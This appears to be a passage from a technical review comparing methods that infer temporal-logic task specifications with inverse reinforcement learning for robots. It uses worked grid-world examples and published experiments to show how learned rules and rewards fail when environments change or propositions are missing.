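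If the experimenters know the true formula, they can check a learner's answer against it. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, make this easier by using a template. Each formula in their hypothesis class joins clauses with "and". A clause requires that something always hold, that a subtask eventually be completed, or that one subtask come before another. The designer supplies the propositions, the labelling function and the candidate constraints and subtasks, so the learner only has to choose among clauses.

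The likelihood used by Shah and colleagues favours strict formulas. If a demonstration satisfies two formulas and one has an extra clause, the longer formula makes that demonstration twice as likely. They also tried a likelihood without this bias, but it tended to favour simple formulas that conveyed little about the task, so some preference for strictness was useful.

In one simulation, an agent had to avoid randomly placed threats and visit five points, three of them in a fixed order. With ten or more demonstrations, the true formula was among the five that the new method rated most probable. The baseline, an earlier method for learning temporal logic called TempLogIn, found none of the required temporal patterns when limited to three clauses and did not finish within 24 hours when allowed five or ten. But TempLogIn had a harder task, because it has to derive its own propositions from the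 measurements. It also needs failed examples, whereas the new method used only successful ones.

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to use failed examples and reported results on a real task. Six people produced 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table. The true specification was to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place whichever of eight items the meal required, and put down the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order.

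With one prior over formulas, the true formula was always among the five most probable. With another, which favoured longer chains of subtasks, the most probable formula after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to be placed before the spoon. This rule was accidental, but only four demonstrations broke it. The penalty for violations was designed so that one failure would cancel four successes, which was not enough to outweigh the 67 demonstrations that followed the rule. Shah and colleagues point out that an extra ordering rule restricts the robot but does not lead it to set the table incorrectly.

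Accuracy here is the number of clauses that the true and inferred formulas share, divided by the number that appear in either. The true formula has 12 clauses, including the implied rule that the large plate comes before the bowl. Adding the fork rule gives a similarity of 12/13, or 92 per cent. Omitting the centrepiece gives 11/12, which is also 92 per cent. An unnecessary ordering rule and a missing safety rule lower the score by almost the same amount, so a reported similarity above 90 per cent doesn't establish that the formula is safe to use.

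Shah and colleagues also inferred formulas from 24 simulated air-combat exercises, which an expert had judged on three objectives. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The better version of their method scored 0.67, 0.71 and 0.88 on the three objectives, compared with 0.53, 0.53 and 0.48 for recurrent neural networks. The networks were a weak baseline because they tended to predict the most common outcome whatever the input, even on the training data.

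The formulas contained accidental rules here as well. One objective was to lose no more than a quarter of the friendly aircraft. The inferred formula correctly included this limit, but it also required destroying three quarters of the enemy's fighters, because the two outcomes often occurred together. Someone reading the formula can spot the extra requirement. It could make the formula reject missions that met the objective, just as the fork rule could make it reject the four acceptable demonstrations that broke that rule.

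Neither paper includes an IRL baseline. The similarity measure could not score one, because a reward function has no clauses to match. A comparison would have to measure behaviour instead, such as how often a robot trained on each output sets the table acceptably.

### What each method was given

Some newer methods need less human input. *Learning Temporal Task Specifications From Demonstrations* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) presents a method that alternates between finding a policy for the current formula and revising the formula to separate the expert's behaviour from that policy's. The policy supplies the contrasting examples, so nobody has to record failures. The designer also doesn't have to define propositions in advance. Fahim and colleagues, whose method does use failed examples, compared it with other LTL learners and found that it came closer to the true formulas when the recordings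 contained errors. Their comparison is useful for choosing a formula learner, but not for deciding whether to use IRL.

A direct comparison of temporal logic inference and IRL would give both learners the same demonstrations, propositions and memory states, with one learner returning a formula and the other a reward. None of the experiments in the table below does this.

| Method tested | Formula or automaton | Propositions or features | Memory | Failed examples | Queries | Did the baseline have the same? |
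|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL on the consent norm (Kasenberg and colleagues) | None | Six state features | None added | No | No | Norm inference was not run |
| Norm inference on random rewards (Kasenberg and colleagues) | Inferred | One proposition per cell | Automaton for each candidate formula | No | No | IRL was not run |
| STL rewards (Puranic and colleagues) | Written by the user | Distances to goal and obstacles | Formulas checked on the path so far | Yes | No | No: IRL had no formulas and only optimal demonstrations |
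| Automaton from queries, then IRL (Memarian and colleagues) | Inferred | Subgoals supplied | Learned automaton | Yes, from queries | Yes | No: one IRL baseline had memory bits and the other had no memory |
| Weighted automaton, then IRL (Wang and Atanasov) | Inferred | Supplied | Learned automaton | Yes, with scores | No | Ordinary IRL uses neither scores nor an automaton |
| Template formulas, 2018 (Shah and colleagues) | Inferred within a template | Supplied | Ordering clauses | No | No | No IRL baseline; TempLogIn had failed examples but no propositions |
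| Template formulas, air combat, 2019 (Shah and colleagues) | Inferred within a template | Supplied | Ordering clauses | Yes | No | No IRL baseline; the neural networks had the same propositions and labels |

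## Experiments that change the environment after learning

Most of the robots in those simulations acted in the same environment as their demonstrators, where a robot with the wrong goal can still behave correctly. Researchers can expose such errors by changing something after learning, such as the position of a charger or the layout of a room. In a simple example, a learned reward sends a robot into lava. A formula would have kept the robot out, but people had written that formula by hand.

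### The missing charger

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed the water and drying tiles from the coloured grid, which left the simpler task of recharging while avoiding lava. They ran maximum-entropy IRL on five demonstrations, using three yes-or-no features for whether the robot is on lava, on a recharge tile, or wet. With the learned reward and a discount factor of 0.69, the best route avoided the lava and reached a recharge tile.

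They then removed the top-left charger and kept the reward and discount factor the same. A safe route to another charger still existed, but the route with the highest discounted reward now went through lava.

The following invented numbers produce the same failure. Each step on a charger gives a reward of 10, and each step on lava gives −2. On the first map, the robot can reach one charger safely at step 3, or cross lava at step 2 and reach another charger at step 3. It stays on whichever charger it reaches, so arriving at step k is worth 10γᵏ/(1 − γ).

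| Route | Arrives at a charger | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Safe route on the first map | Step 3 | 10.6 |
| Route through lava on either map | Step 3 | 9.6 |
| Safe route after the nearer charger is gone | Step 8 | 1.7 |

The robot takes the safe route on the first map and the lava route on the second. It would avoid the lava on the second map only if the lava penalty were above about 18.8. On the first map, any penalty above zero produces the safe route, so a designer watching the robot there cannot tell whether the penalty is 2 or 20.

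Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues acknowledge that a different discount factor could prevent the failure, but object that searching for one requires the supervision that automatic learning was meant to avoid. It is also hard to know whether to raise or lower the discount factor. In the example, raising it makes five extra steps of charging more valuable to the robot, so at 0.95 the penalty would have to exceed about 43. A penalty of 2 would be enough only if the discount factor fell to about one sixth. But if the charger gave a reward of 10 only once, raising the discount factor to 0.96 would solve the problem.

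### A given rule and a learned one

The formula H(¬red) ∧ P(yellow) avoids this failure, but Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues programmed it into the robot rather than inferring it from demonstrations. The learner searched only for the missing drying rule. Each of the 930 candidates combined the programmed formula with one more requirement from the grammar.

From the same five demonstrations, the learner found exactly this rule in about 95 seconds, averaging 0.4 seconds for each of the 172 candidates it scored. The rule refers to colours and their order, so a planner can use it on any grid with the same colours.

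Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues say that the combined formula is robust to changes like the missing charger. They did not test this, but it follows from the definition of the score if the moves have predictable results and a safe route fits within the time limit, because then every route through lava scores 0 and at least one safe route scores 1. This is true whether a person or an algorithm wrote the formula. The experiment does not show whether the learner would have found "never touch lava" from the five recordings.

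A designer could have given the IRL robot the same help by forbidding moves onto red tiles and letting it learn a reward for everything else. The robot would then have stayed out of the lava on both maps. The example is therefore good evidence that a learned penalty can be too small, but it provides little evidence about how reliably an algorithm can learn a prohibition.

Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) deliberately divide the work this way in *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*. Their learner builds an automaton from demonstrations, and the user supplies the safety rules. The algorithm applies these rules throughout learning, so the automaton can never accept an unsafe trace. In their example, an underwater robot learns to visit a shipwreck and a school of fish in either order, and the user can require it to avoid coral reefs.

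Watanabe and colleagues criticise learned rewards and policies as fragile because they are specific to the training environment. This is a fair criticism of a reward that assigns a number to each grid cell. But the lava robot's reward used features such as "on lava", which apply to a new map as easily as a formula's propositions do. That reward failed because its feature weights were wrong for a choice the robot had not faced before.

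### Rewards designed to transfer

IRL researchers have developed methods for learning rewards that still work in new conditions. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that their method, AIRL, recovers rewards that are robust to changes in dynamics, and that it greatly outperforms earlier methods in such tests. AIRL trains a policy together with a classifier that tries to distinguish the policy's moves from the expert's. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the classifier's estimate that a move came from the expert as

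D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

In the version meant for rewards that depend only on the state,

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is the learned reward. The other two terms absorb changes to the reward that leave the best behaviour the same.

It is possible to see why this works by assuming that training succeeds. The best classifier has f(s, a, s′) = ln π(a | s), where π is now the expert's policy. If the expert follows the entropy model with β = 1 and each action has only one outcome, then

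ln π(a | s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)

This has the same form as f, with the true reward r in place of g and the value function V in place of h. If g could also depend on the action, then g = ln π and h = 0 would fit equally well, which would reward copying the demonstrator. Restricting g to states rules out this solution, and AIRL can then identify the true reward up to a constant if that reward depends only on the state.

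*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes how researchers test this kind of transfer. They change the dynamics of the robot or its environment, keep the goal the same, and train a new policy on the learned reward without new demonstrations. The missing charger is a different kind of change because the robot moves as before but has to choose between a short route through lava and a long safe one, a choice no demonstrator faced.

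A guarantee that the learner recovers the true reward would cover this case too, because the true reward includes the correct lava penalty, but the learner would need far more than five recordings. In the invented example, a demonstrator who follows the entropy model and whose lava penalty is L chooses the safe route on the first map with odds of exp(0.476L) to 1. She crosses lava on about one journey in 118 if her penalty is 10, and on about one in 13,700 if it is 20. Five safe recordings are therefore only 1.04 times as likely under a penalty of 20 as under a penalty of 10. On the second map, however, a robot with a penalty of 10 enters the lava and a robot with a penalty of 20 does not. With 500 safe recordings, the ratio rises to about 70.

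*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that conditions that guarantee transfer when the learner knows the experts' policies exactly may not guarantee it when the learner has only a finite set of demonstrations.

For example, a robot might be able to pull a lever, at an unknown cost c, that takes it to a tile of unknown value x with probability p. The demonstrator's choices give an estimate of px − c, but the learner cannot separate x from c using one environment. Given exact values of px − c from two environments, the learner can solve for both, even if p is 0.50 in one and 0.51 in the other. But if each estimate can be off by 0.05, the calculated value of x can be off by 10. If p is instead 0.1 in one environment and 0.9 in the other, the error is at most 0.125. The paper also gives guarantees for learning transferable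 rewards from finite data.

An IRL method can also consider a range of possible rewards instead of committing to one. If it treats every lava penalty between 1 and 100 as possible and plans for the worst case, it takes the long, safe route on the second map. But it will be just as cautious about water if no demonstrator happened to touch any.

### Learning rules from detours

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues infer a rule by comparing demonstrators with a robot that moves at random. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2021), in *Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations*, assume instead that the demonstrator tries to minimise a quantity, such as the length of her path, while obeying an LTL formula. If she takes a detour, they infer that a rule required it.

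The algorithm starts with the smallest formulas and selects one that every demonstration satisfies. A planner then looks for a trajectory that also satisfies the formula but improves on the demonstration's objective value by more than a set tolerance. If it finds one, the formula must be missing a requirement. The algorithm stores that trajectory as an example that later formulas must exclude, then selects another formula. When it runs out of formulas of one size, it moves on to larger ones.

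Chou and colleagues prove that this procedure returns the shortest formula that makes the demonstrations optimal. The proof assumes that the planner finds a trajectory with a lower objective value whenever one exists, that small changes to a demonstration's path cannot lower its objective value, and that the true formula is in the hypothesis class.

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (2020), an earlier paper by Chou and colleagues, had already described most of their simulated experiments. In one of them, a robot has to visit a mug, then a coffee machine and then a goal, while avoiding two obstacles. On one floor plan, the most efficient route already passes the coffee machine before the goal. From a demonstration on that floor plan, the learner recovered the other requirements but not the rule that the coffee machine comes before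 the goal. It found the complete formula once it also had a demonstration from a floor plan where the robot had to double back to the coffee machine. Chou and colleagues then used the formula to plan a route on a third floor plan.

The missing ordering rule is the same kind of error as the small lava penalty. In both cases, the demonstrator would have behaved the same way under the wrong goal, so the mistake only matters where the right behaviour takes more effort. Using temporal logic does not prevent these errors, but demonstrations from varied environments can.

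Looking for detours does help to exclude accidental rules. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm had to press the button on a faucet, grasp a cup and take it to a customer, keeping the cup upright after grasping it. Both human demonstrations also passed through a region where the robot could have handed off the cup. Under a score that favours strict formulas, this could have counted as evidence for a rule. The new method left the region out because passing through it did not lengthen the route. It recovered the right formula in three rounds of about 30 minutes each, and the arm could then plan from new starting positions.

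The tolerance limits what the method can detect. Chou and colleagues set it at 70 per cent for the arm because the human demonstrations were far from optimal. If a demonstration costs 17, only trajectories that cost less than 10 count against a formula. The search for lower-cost trajectories could therefore miss a rule that adds 3 to the cost.

In another simulation, a quadrotor has to visit three regions around a building without hitting it. The learner had to infer the positions of the regions and the building, the formula, and the weights in the cost function. From four demonstrations, it recovered the formula and the cost weights exactly in 44 minutes. With only one demonstration, it swapped the building with one of the regions, so the formula required the quadrotor to visit the box that the designers had meant for the building. A planner that kept the same box numbering at a new site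 would fly the quadrotor into the building there. Two demonstrations were enough to correct the mistake.

The final test used a physical arm in a rearranged room. Someone demonstrated the task once in virtual reality. The task was to put a can of soup in a box, deliver the box, and then move some crackers to a second place, keeping the gripper upright while it held the box. In five minutes, the learner rejected 13 formulas and then found the right one. Two of the rejected formulas would have made the arm go near a mustard bottle, which had been in the way during the demonstration.

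The real room had different furniture, and the objects were in different places. A camera estimated their positions, and the arm completed the task even though the software misidentified the mustard bottle as upside down. This change is more demanding than removing one tile from a grid, but Chou and colleagues report a single execution and no success rate. They also gave the learner a lot of help by supplying the cost function and 15 propositions and defining a new logical operator for the task. They then limited the formula to four uses of "and", four of the new operator, one ordering operator and one "eventually". The true formula uses every one of these except the "eventually".

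Chou and colleagues argue that IRL may overfit to its training environment, but they compared their method only with another temporal logic learner, not with an IRL baseline.

### Learned constraints compared with IRL

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) tested learned formulas in new environments on a larger scale and included two methods related to IRL. In inverse logic-constraint learning (ILCL), the robot starts with a reward for its main task and learns a temporal logic constraint from demonstrations.

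The method alternates between two steps. It first trains a policy to maximize reward while satisfying the current formula. It then runs a genetic search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies and that rules out as many of the earlier policies' trajectories as possible. Like Chou and colleagues' method, it assumes that a demonstrator who passes up an easier or more rewarding course of action is obeying a rule.

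| Task | Rule to learn | Demonstrations | Change after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, first version | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | Larger maps with different numbers, sizes and positions of coloured regions |
| Navigation, second version | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | The same |
| Wiping | Press on the surface between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | Wavy surfaces |
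| Peg insertion | Keep the peg in contact with the gripper and the hole while inserting it | 100 | Holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees instead of at most 10 |

Cho and colleagues trained a new policy for each new environment with the learned constraint or reward. A run counted as a violation if it broke the true rule at any step. ILCL had the lowest violation rate on every task. Every baseline broke the rule in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except a hierarchical version of AIRL on the wiping task, which often got stuck at the starting point without wiping.

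ILCL also broke the rules fairly often, with a violation rate of 32.5 per cent on the first navigation task before the environment changed and 63.3 per cent on peg insertion with the new tilts. Cho and colleagues point out that a brief, slight violation counts as much as a serious one, and that most of the peg violations were slight. They also blame the training method, which allows some violations in exchange for reward.

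To separate errors in the formula from errors in the policy, they took one learned formula for each task and examined 1,000 trajectories that satisfied it. Of these trajectories, 1.3 and 18.5 per cent still violated the true rule in the two navigation tasks, 0 per cent in the wiping task and 11.2 per cent in the peg task. If the peg formula is typical, most of the 63.3 per cent came from the policy's failure to follow the learned formula.

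The training method helps to explain both the failures and the advantage over a fixed reward. It subtracts λC from the task reward, where C measures how badly a trajectory violates the formula and λ is a penalty weight. The penalty is finite, like the one on lava, but training adjusts λ in each new environment and increases it while there are too many violations. If keeping the robot out of lava takes a penalty of 18.8 on one map and 43 on another, training can in principle reach both. A reward that IRL learned on the first map keeps the same penalty everywhere.

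The comparison does not isolate the benefit of logic. ILCL received the true task reward, whereas the IRL baselines had to learn theirs, although Cho and colleagues gave them extra features. Three other baselines learned numerical constraints on individual states and actions, without memory, while ILCL's policy could use the memory states of an automaton. No baseline combined a numerical constraint with that memory.

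Transfer was also easier because Cho and colleagues measured the peg's tilt relative to the hole, so the learned rule means the same thing when the hole is on its side. This may explain why one formula could work at every angle, but it does not explain ILCL's advantage, since all the methods had the features needed for the true constraints. A physical arm also inserted pegs into holes tilted by −25, 60 and 90 degrees, after four hours of training in each case. Cho and colleagues present these trials as demonstrations of the method and do not give a success rate.

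### Formulas that fail in a new environment

Some of the formulas that ILCL learned contain errors that would matter only in particular situations. With "red" standing for the distance to the nearest red region, and similarly for the other colours, the true rule for the first navigation task is

G(red > 0.2) ∧ ((blue > 0.25) U (green < 0.08))

The example of a learned formula is

(G(red > 0.205) ∧ (blue > 0.267)) U (green < 0.081)

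The requirement to avoid red is now inside the "until". If the robot starts close enough to green, it satisfies the whole formula immediately and can then drive through red. From any other starting point, the two formulas agree except for the small differences in distance. If no demonstrator started beside green, the error could not be found from the recordings. The learned formula for visiting the three regions in order has a similar flaw, because a robot that starts beside red satisfies it without going to green or blue.

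The learned rule for the peg is too strict in one respect. The true rule requires the peg to tilt by more than about 35 degrees at some point and to keep the right contacts from then on. The learned rule also requires the tilt at that point to be less than 39.4 degrees. A robot could obey the true rule but break the learned one if it moved fast enough to skip the range between about 35 and 39.4 degrees in a single time step, both when tilting the peg and when straightening it.

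A correct formula can also become impossible to satisfy. If the only remaining charger on the grid is behind lava, every trace scores 0, so the robot has no reason to prefer waiting over walking into the lava. In the earlier example, an IRL robot with a lava penalty of 25 would stay where it was, because the route through lava would have a value of about −1.3. A designer could get the same behaviour from logic by ranking "avoid lava" above "recharge", as Puranic and colleagues do with their hard and soft requirements.

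Time limits can have the same effect. If the drying robot's traces are six steps long and the nearest safe charger is now eight steps away, no trace can satisfy the formula, even though the robot could recharge safely with more time. Cho and colleagues doubled the time available in their new navigation and peg environments, so their tests did not include this problem.

A formula also treats all failures as equally bad, which matters when the new environment is riskier than the old one. Suppose a robot taking a short route past lava reaches the charger on 90 per cent of attempts, but wind blows it into the lava on the other 10 per cent. A longer route has no lava, but the robot runs out of time on 20 per cent of attempts. A robot that maximises its chance of satisfying H(¬red) ∧ P(yellow) takes the short route. With a reward of 1 for recharging and a penalty of 5 for lava, the expected reward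 is 0.4 for the short route and 0.8 for the long one, so a robot that maximises expected reward takes the long one.

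## Experiments with missing, noisy or learned propositions

In most of the experiments described so far, people chose the propositions and a simulator evaluated them without error. If a proposition is missing or unreliable, a learner can return the wrong formula and still assign it a high probability. Researchers have measured the same problem in IRL when features are missing or unreliable.

### The drying rule without "brown"

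If the designer of the coloured grid leaves *brown* out of the vocabulary, the recordings show the drying tiles as plain tiles, so no formula can express the drying rule. The closest substitute is "never recharge after touching water", or H(yellow ⇒ ¬P blue).

The table below applies the trace likelihood of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues to ten demonstrations. In all ten, the robot is dry when it recharges and has not touched lava. In four, it steps into water and dries off before recharging. The success rates for random behaviour are invented.

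| Candidate task | Random success rate | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid lava and recharge | 10% | 10 of 10 | 23.0 |
| The same, and never recharge after water | 6% | 6 of 10 | 10.4 |
| The complete task, which requires *brown* | 7% | 10 of 10 | 26.6 |

With *brown* in the vocabulary, the complete task is about 35 times as probable as "avoid lava and recharge". Without *brown*, the learner has to choose between the first two candidates. The four robots that dried off contradict the substitute rule, so "avoid lava and recharge" is about 300,000 times as probable as that rule. The learner returns "avoid lava and recharge", and a robot that follows it may recharge while wet.

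The formula shows no sign of the mistake. It is short, both of its requirements are correct, and every demonstration satisfies it. A reader can see and question an accidental extra rule in the formula, such as placing the fork before the spoon, but will notice that the drying rule is missing only if they already know that water matters.

If the grammar can count steps, the learner may find a different substitute. In the corridor, the robot can get from the water to the charger in two moves, or in four if it dries off on the way. The rule "don't recharge within three moves of touching water" accepts the longer route and rejects the shorter one. On a larger grid, however, a wet robot could obey this rule by wandering over plain tiles for long enough.

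Kasenberg and colleagues raise the objection to their own method that a real robot may lack propositions for some morally relevant signals. They concede this, but reply that IRL also tends to rely on a set of features.

This reply is correct for the coloured grid. Suppose an IRL learner is given the three remaining colours and a record of whether the robot has touched water. Among random traces that avoid lava and reach a charger, four in ten recharge after touching water. The proportion is the same in the demonstrations, so maximum-entropy IRL gives recharging after water a weight of zero, and the IRL robot may also recharge while wet.

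### Unreliable propositions

Misreading a single tile can have the same effect as leaving out the proposition. If the vocabulary includes *brown* but the sensor misses it in one of the four demonstrations where the robot dries off, that robot appears to recharge while wet. The score of the complete task then falls from 26.6 to 20.8, and "avoid lava and recharge" becomes about ten times as probable.

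More data makes this worse if the sensor keeps missing a quarter of the drying stops. After 100 recordings with the same proportions, the incomplete formula is about seven billion times as probable as the complete one. The learner needs a model of the sensor, such as the limit on wrong readings that Fahim and colleagues use.

Memory also makes the effects of an error last longer. If a sensor falsely reports *blue* on 2 per cent of steps, a penalty for the current tile is wrong only on those steps, but the drying automaton stays in "wet" after a false reading until the robot reaches a brown tile. The chance of at least one false reading over 15 steps is 26 per cent.

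*Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (Dewidar and Umili, 2025) cites several earlier methods that allow for noisy propositions, including one by Li and colleagues. Shehab and colleagues point out that such methods still need a labelling function to start from, even if it is noisy.

### Detecting a missing feature

An IRL robot can estimate whether any of its candidate rewards explains a demonstration well. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a likelihood in which the probability of a trace ξ is proportional to

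exp(−β θ·Φ(ξ))

Here Φ(ξ) contains the trace's feature totals, θ contains their weights in a cost function, and β measures how closely the demonstrator minimises that cost. A β of zero means random behaviour. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues infer it together with θ. They restrict θ to length 1, since otherwise doubling the weights and halving β would give the same probabilities. If the most probable β is low for every θ, the robot can stop and ask for clarification.

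In a test of this, 12 people guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficient movement, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they tried to keep it away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, β was low for all the weights.

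The warning sometimes failed when the person was in a different position. Some paths that kept the cup away from the person also kept it away from the laptop. From one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the demonstrator cared about the laptop. Other demonstrators took paths that ignored the laptop, and the robot's confidence was low when it considered all 12 demonstrations together. The method can therefore detect a missing feature only if some demonstrations separate it from the features the robot already has.

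The method can also give a false alarm. The table feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best path lowered the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which looked like poor performance even though the robot had the right feature. A single demonstration did not clearly identify the goal, but all 12 together did.

Bobu and colleagues also ran a study in which 12 people pushed the arm to correct its movements. The robot compared the effort of each push with the least effort that would have changed its known features by the same amount. For example, someone turning the cup upright might also lower it slightly. A gentle downward push would have lowered it just as much, so the extra effort suggests that the person was trying to change something else.

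When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its behaviour was significantly closer to what the experimenters had specified if it discounted these poorly explained pushes than if it learned from every push. When it had the feature, the two approaches did not differ significantly. The method reduces the harm from a missing feature, but the robot still can't learn what the person wanted.

Bobu and colleagues warn that a missing feature is harder to detect when the hypothesis class is more expressive. In the extreme case analysed by Cao and colleagues, an unrestricted reward can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a missing feature goes undetected.

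### Could a formula learner detect the gap?

Bobu and colleagues mention temporal logic specifications as another way to represent a person's objectives, but their experiments use only weighted costs. In the trace likelihood for formulas, the closest equivalent of β is λ, which measures how strongly demonstrators favour success. Fitting λ would not reveal that *brown* is missing, because all ten demonstrations satisfy "avoid lava and recharge" and the best-fitting λ is therefore infinite, which corresponds to complete confidence.

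A detector would have to consider the robot's actions as well as whether it succeeded. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* already calculates how surprising a demonstration is under a candidate task. If no available formula explains why the robot walks to a brown tile and back, the demonstration will remain surprising throughout the search. The planner used by Chou and colleagues would keep finding a shorter route from the water to the charger until the search ran out of formulas or found a substitute, such as the rule about three moves.

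A designer could treat either outcome as a warning, but would still have to determine whether the vocabulary was incomplete or the demonstrator had wandered. A short detour might not trigger the warning if the planner's tolerance is as large as the one Chou and colleagues used for their robot arm.

### Adding the missing feature

People can teach a robot a missing feature directly. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, ask a person to move the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. To teach distance from a laptop, the person starts with the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away. She doesn't have to give numbers, because the order of the states is enough. A recording of 20 states gives 190 comparisons between an earlier state and a later one. Once the robot has learned the feature, it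 uses ordinary demonstrations or corrections to learn how much the feature matters.

On a physical arm, the learned features closely resembled the true ones. The resulting rewards also generalised better than those from deep IRL, which learns features and rewards together in a neural network. Because of the pandemic, the researchers ran their user study online with a simulated arm. Non-experts could still teach useful features, but the advantage over deep IRL was less clear with their noisier input.

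The method requires the person to know what is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), an earlier version of this work, justifies this assumption on the grounds that the person is asked for a feature only after she has corrected the robot, when she presumably knows what she was trying to change. That is reasonable for a cup held over a laptop. On the grid, however, she might not realise that the robot needs a feature for brown tiles until she sees it recharge while wet. If she does know, she could just as well tell a formula learner to add *brown*.

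Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, use a language model to suggest the feature instead. The robot first plans the best trajectory under its current reward. The language model receives this trajectory, the human demonstration and a short task description, and suggests a feature that could explain the difference. It then writes code to calculate the feature, and maximum-entropy IRL fits new weights. The process repeats until the robot's trajectory is close enough to the demonstration.

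Peng and colleagues tested the method, with GPT-4o as the language model, on 5-by-5 grids and a simulated robot arm. They moved the goal after learning and scored the new trajectories on a scale where 1 is the best possible under the true reward. The average scores were 1.00 for avoiding a stove, 1.00 for avoiding lava, 0.99 for visiting water, and 0.90 for a task where the arm had to keep a cup away from a laptop.

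These simulations used information that a real robot would not have. The program checked whether a feature was still missing by comparing the two trajectories on the true features. Peng and colleagues suggest that a person could make this judgement instead, but that person might approve a robot that happened to behave correctly in the cases they saw.

The method would also need memory to learn the drying rule. A language model could well suggest *brown* after comparing a robot that dries off with one that goes straight from water to yellow. But the reward is a weighted sum of features of individual states, so a positive weight on *brown* would also reward a dry robot for visiting brown tiles.

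### Rewards written as code

A language model can also write the whole reward function. Many systems that do this start from a written task rather than demonstrations. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) gives Eureka and Text2Reward as examples. Its own method searches for code that selects the robot's observations as well as its rewards. *EvoNav* (2026) starts from a simple reward function for robot navigation and a list of metrics and constraints. If someone has to write "dry off after touching water" in the instructions, the system has not learned the rule from behaviour.

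*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses demonstrations without a task description. A language model is given states from expert and random trajectories and writes several reward functions in Python. *GRACE* scores each function by how well it gives high values to expert states and low values to the others. The model then revises the better functions, using examples of states that they scored wrongly. In some experiments, a robot trains on the best function, and its trajectories provide further negative examples.

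The table compares success rates on BabyAI, a set of simulated grid tasks. GAIL is an imitation method that trains a neural network to distinguish the robot's behaviour from the expert's. GRACE used 8 expert demonstrations per task and GAIL used 2,000.

| Task | Trained on the true reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to a red ball among other objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Open two doors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
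| Open the matching door | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Place an object between others | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Several tasks with one reward function | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.31 |

Sapora and colleagues created the matching-door and placement tasks themselves, so the language model could not have seen published solutions. They report that GRACE's rewards separated expert states from the others perfectly on all the BabyAI tasks, yet robots trained on the matching-door reward succeeded less than half as often as those trained on the true reward. This may be because a reward can identify success correctly but give the robot too little guidance on the way there. When the reward for the two-door task had this problem, the language model rewrote it to increase steadily along the expert's path, which greatly improved learning.

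GRACE did less well on a simulated humanoid, where it scored 5,809 or 5,921 points depending on the language model, while GAIL scored 6,521 with 200 demonstrations. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble interpreting the long lists of numbers that describe the humanoid's state.

GRACE's reward functions take a single state as input. This works in BabyAI, where a program can check whether a door is open. The researchers treated only the last state of each expert trajectory there as a positive example. It would not work for the drying rule, because a robot that dried off and one that is still wet can both finish on the same yellow tile.

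### Learning labels and memory together

Some methods learn the propositions and the memory together. Shehab and colleagues extend their method for learning reward machines to a learner that sees only cells and action probabilities, not labels. As before, histories that lead to different behaviour in the same cell must end in different nodes of the machine, but the logic solver must now choose each cell's label as well as the transitions between nodes.

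This approach could recover the missing *brown*. In the corridor, the demonstrator goes west from the plain tile at first, but east after visiting the brown tile. The method has an optional constraint under which repeating a label does not change the node again. With this constraint, a machine with two nodes can explain this behaviour only if the brown tile has a different label from both the plain tile and the blue one. Without it, a larger machine could count steps instead.

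Shehab and colleagues tested two tasks on 4-by-4 grids in which the robot sometimes slipped. One was to travel back and forth between a pickup point and a drop-off point without entering a danger zone, and the other was to patrol four rooms in order. Histories of up to nine steps were enough to recover the correct labels and machine for both tasks, apart from the names of the nodes and labels.

The patrol task produced about 414 million pairs of histories that had to end in different nodes, and storing them took nearly 25 gigabytes. To reduce this, Shehab and colleagues developed a version of the method that queries the demonstrator. It starts with shorter histories and samples some of the machines that still fit the data. It then searches for pairs of histories that about half of these machines send to the same node and half to different nodes. If the demonstrator acts differently after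 the two histories, that eliminates about half the machines.

| | Pickup and drop-off | Patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates before the questions | More than 150,000 | 1,152 |
| Machines sampled to choose questions | 100 | 200 |
| Runs that found the correct solution | All 15, with histories of up to 12 steps | 96.6% of 30, with histories of up to 13 steps |
| Result with random questions | Almost no progress, even at 20 steps | 378 candidates left on average at 13 steps |

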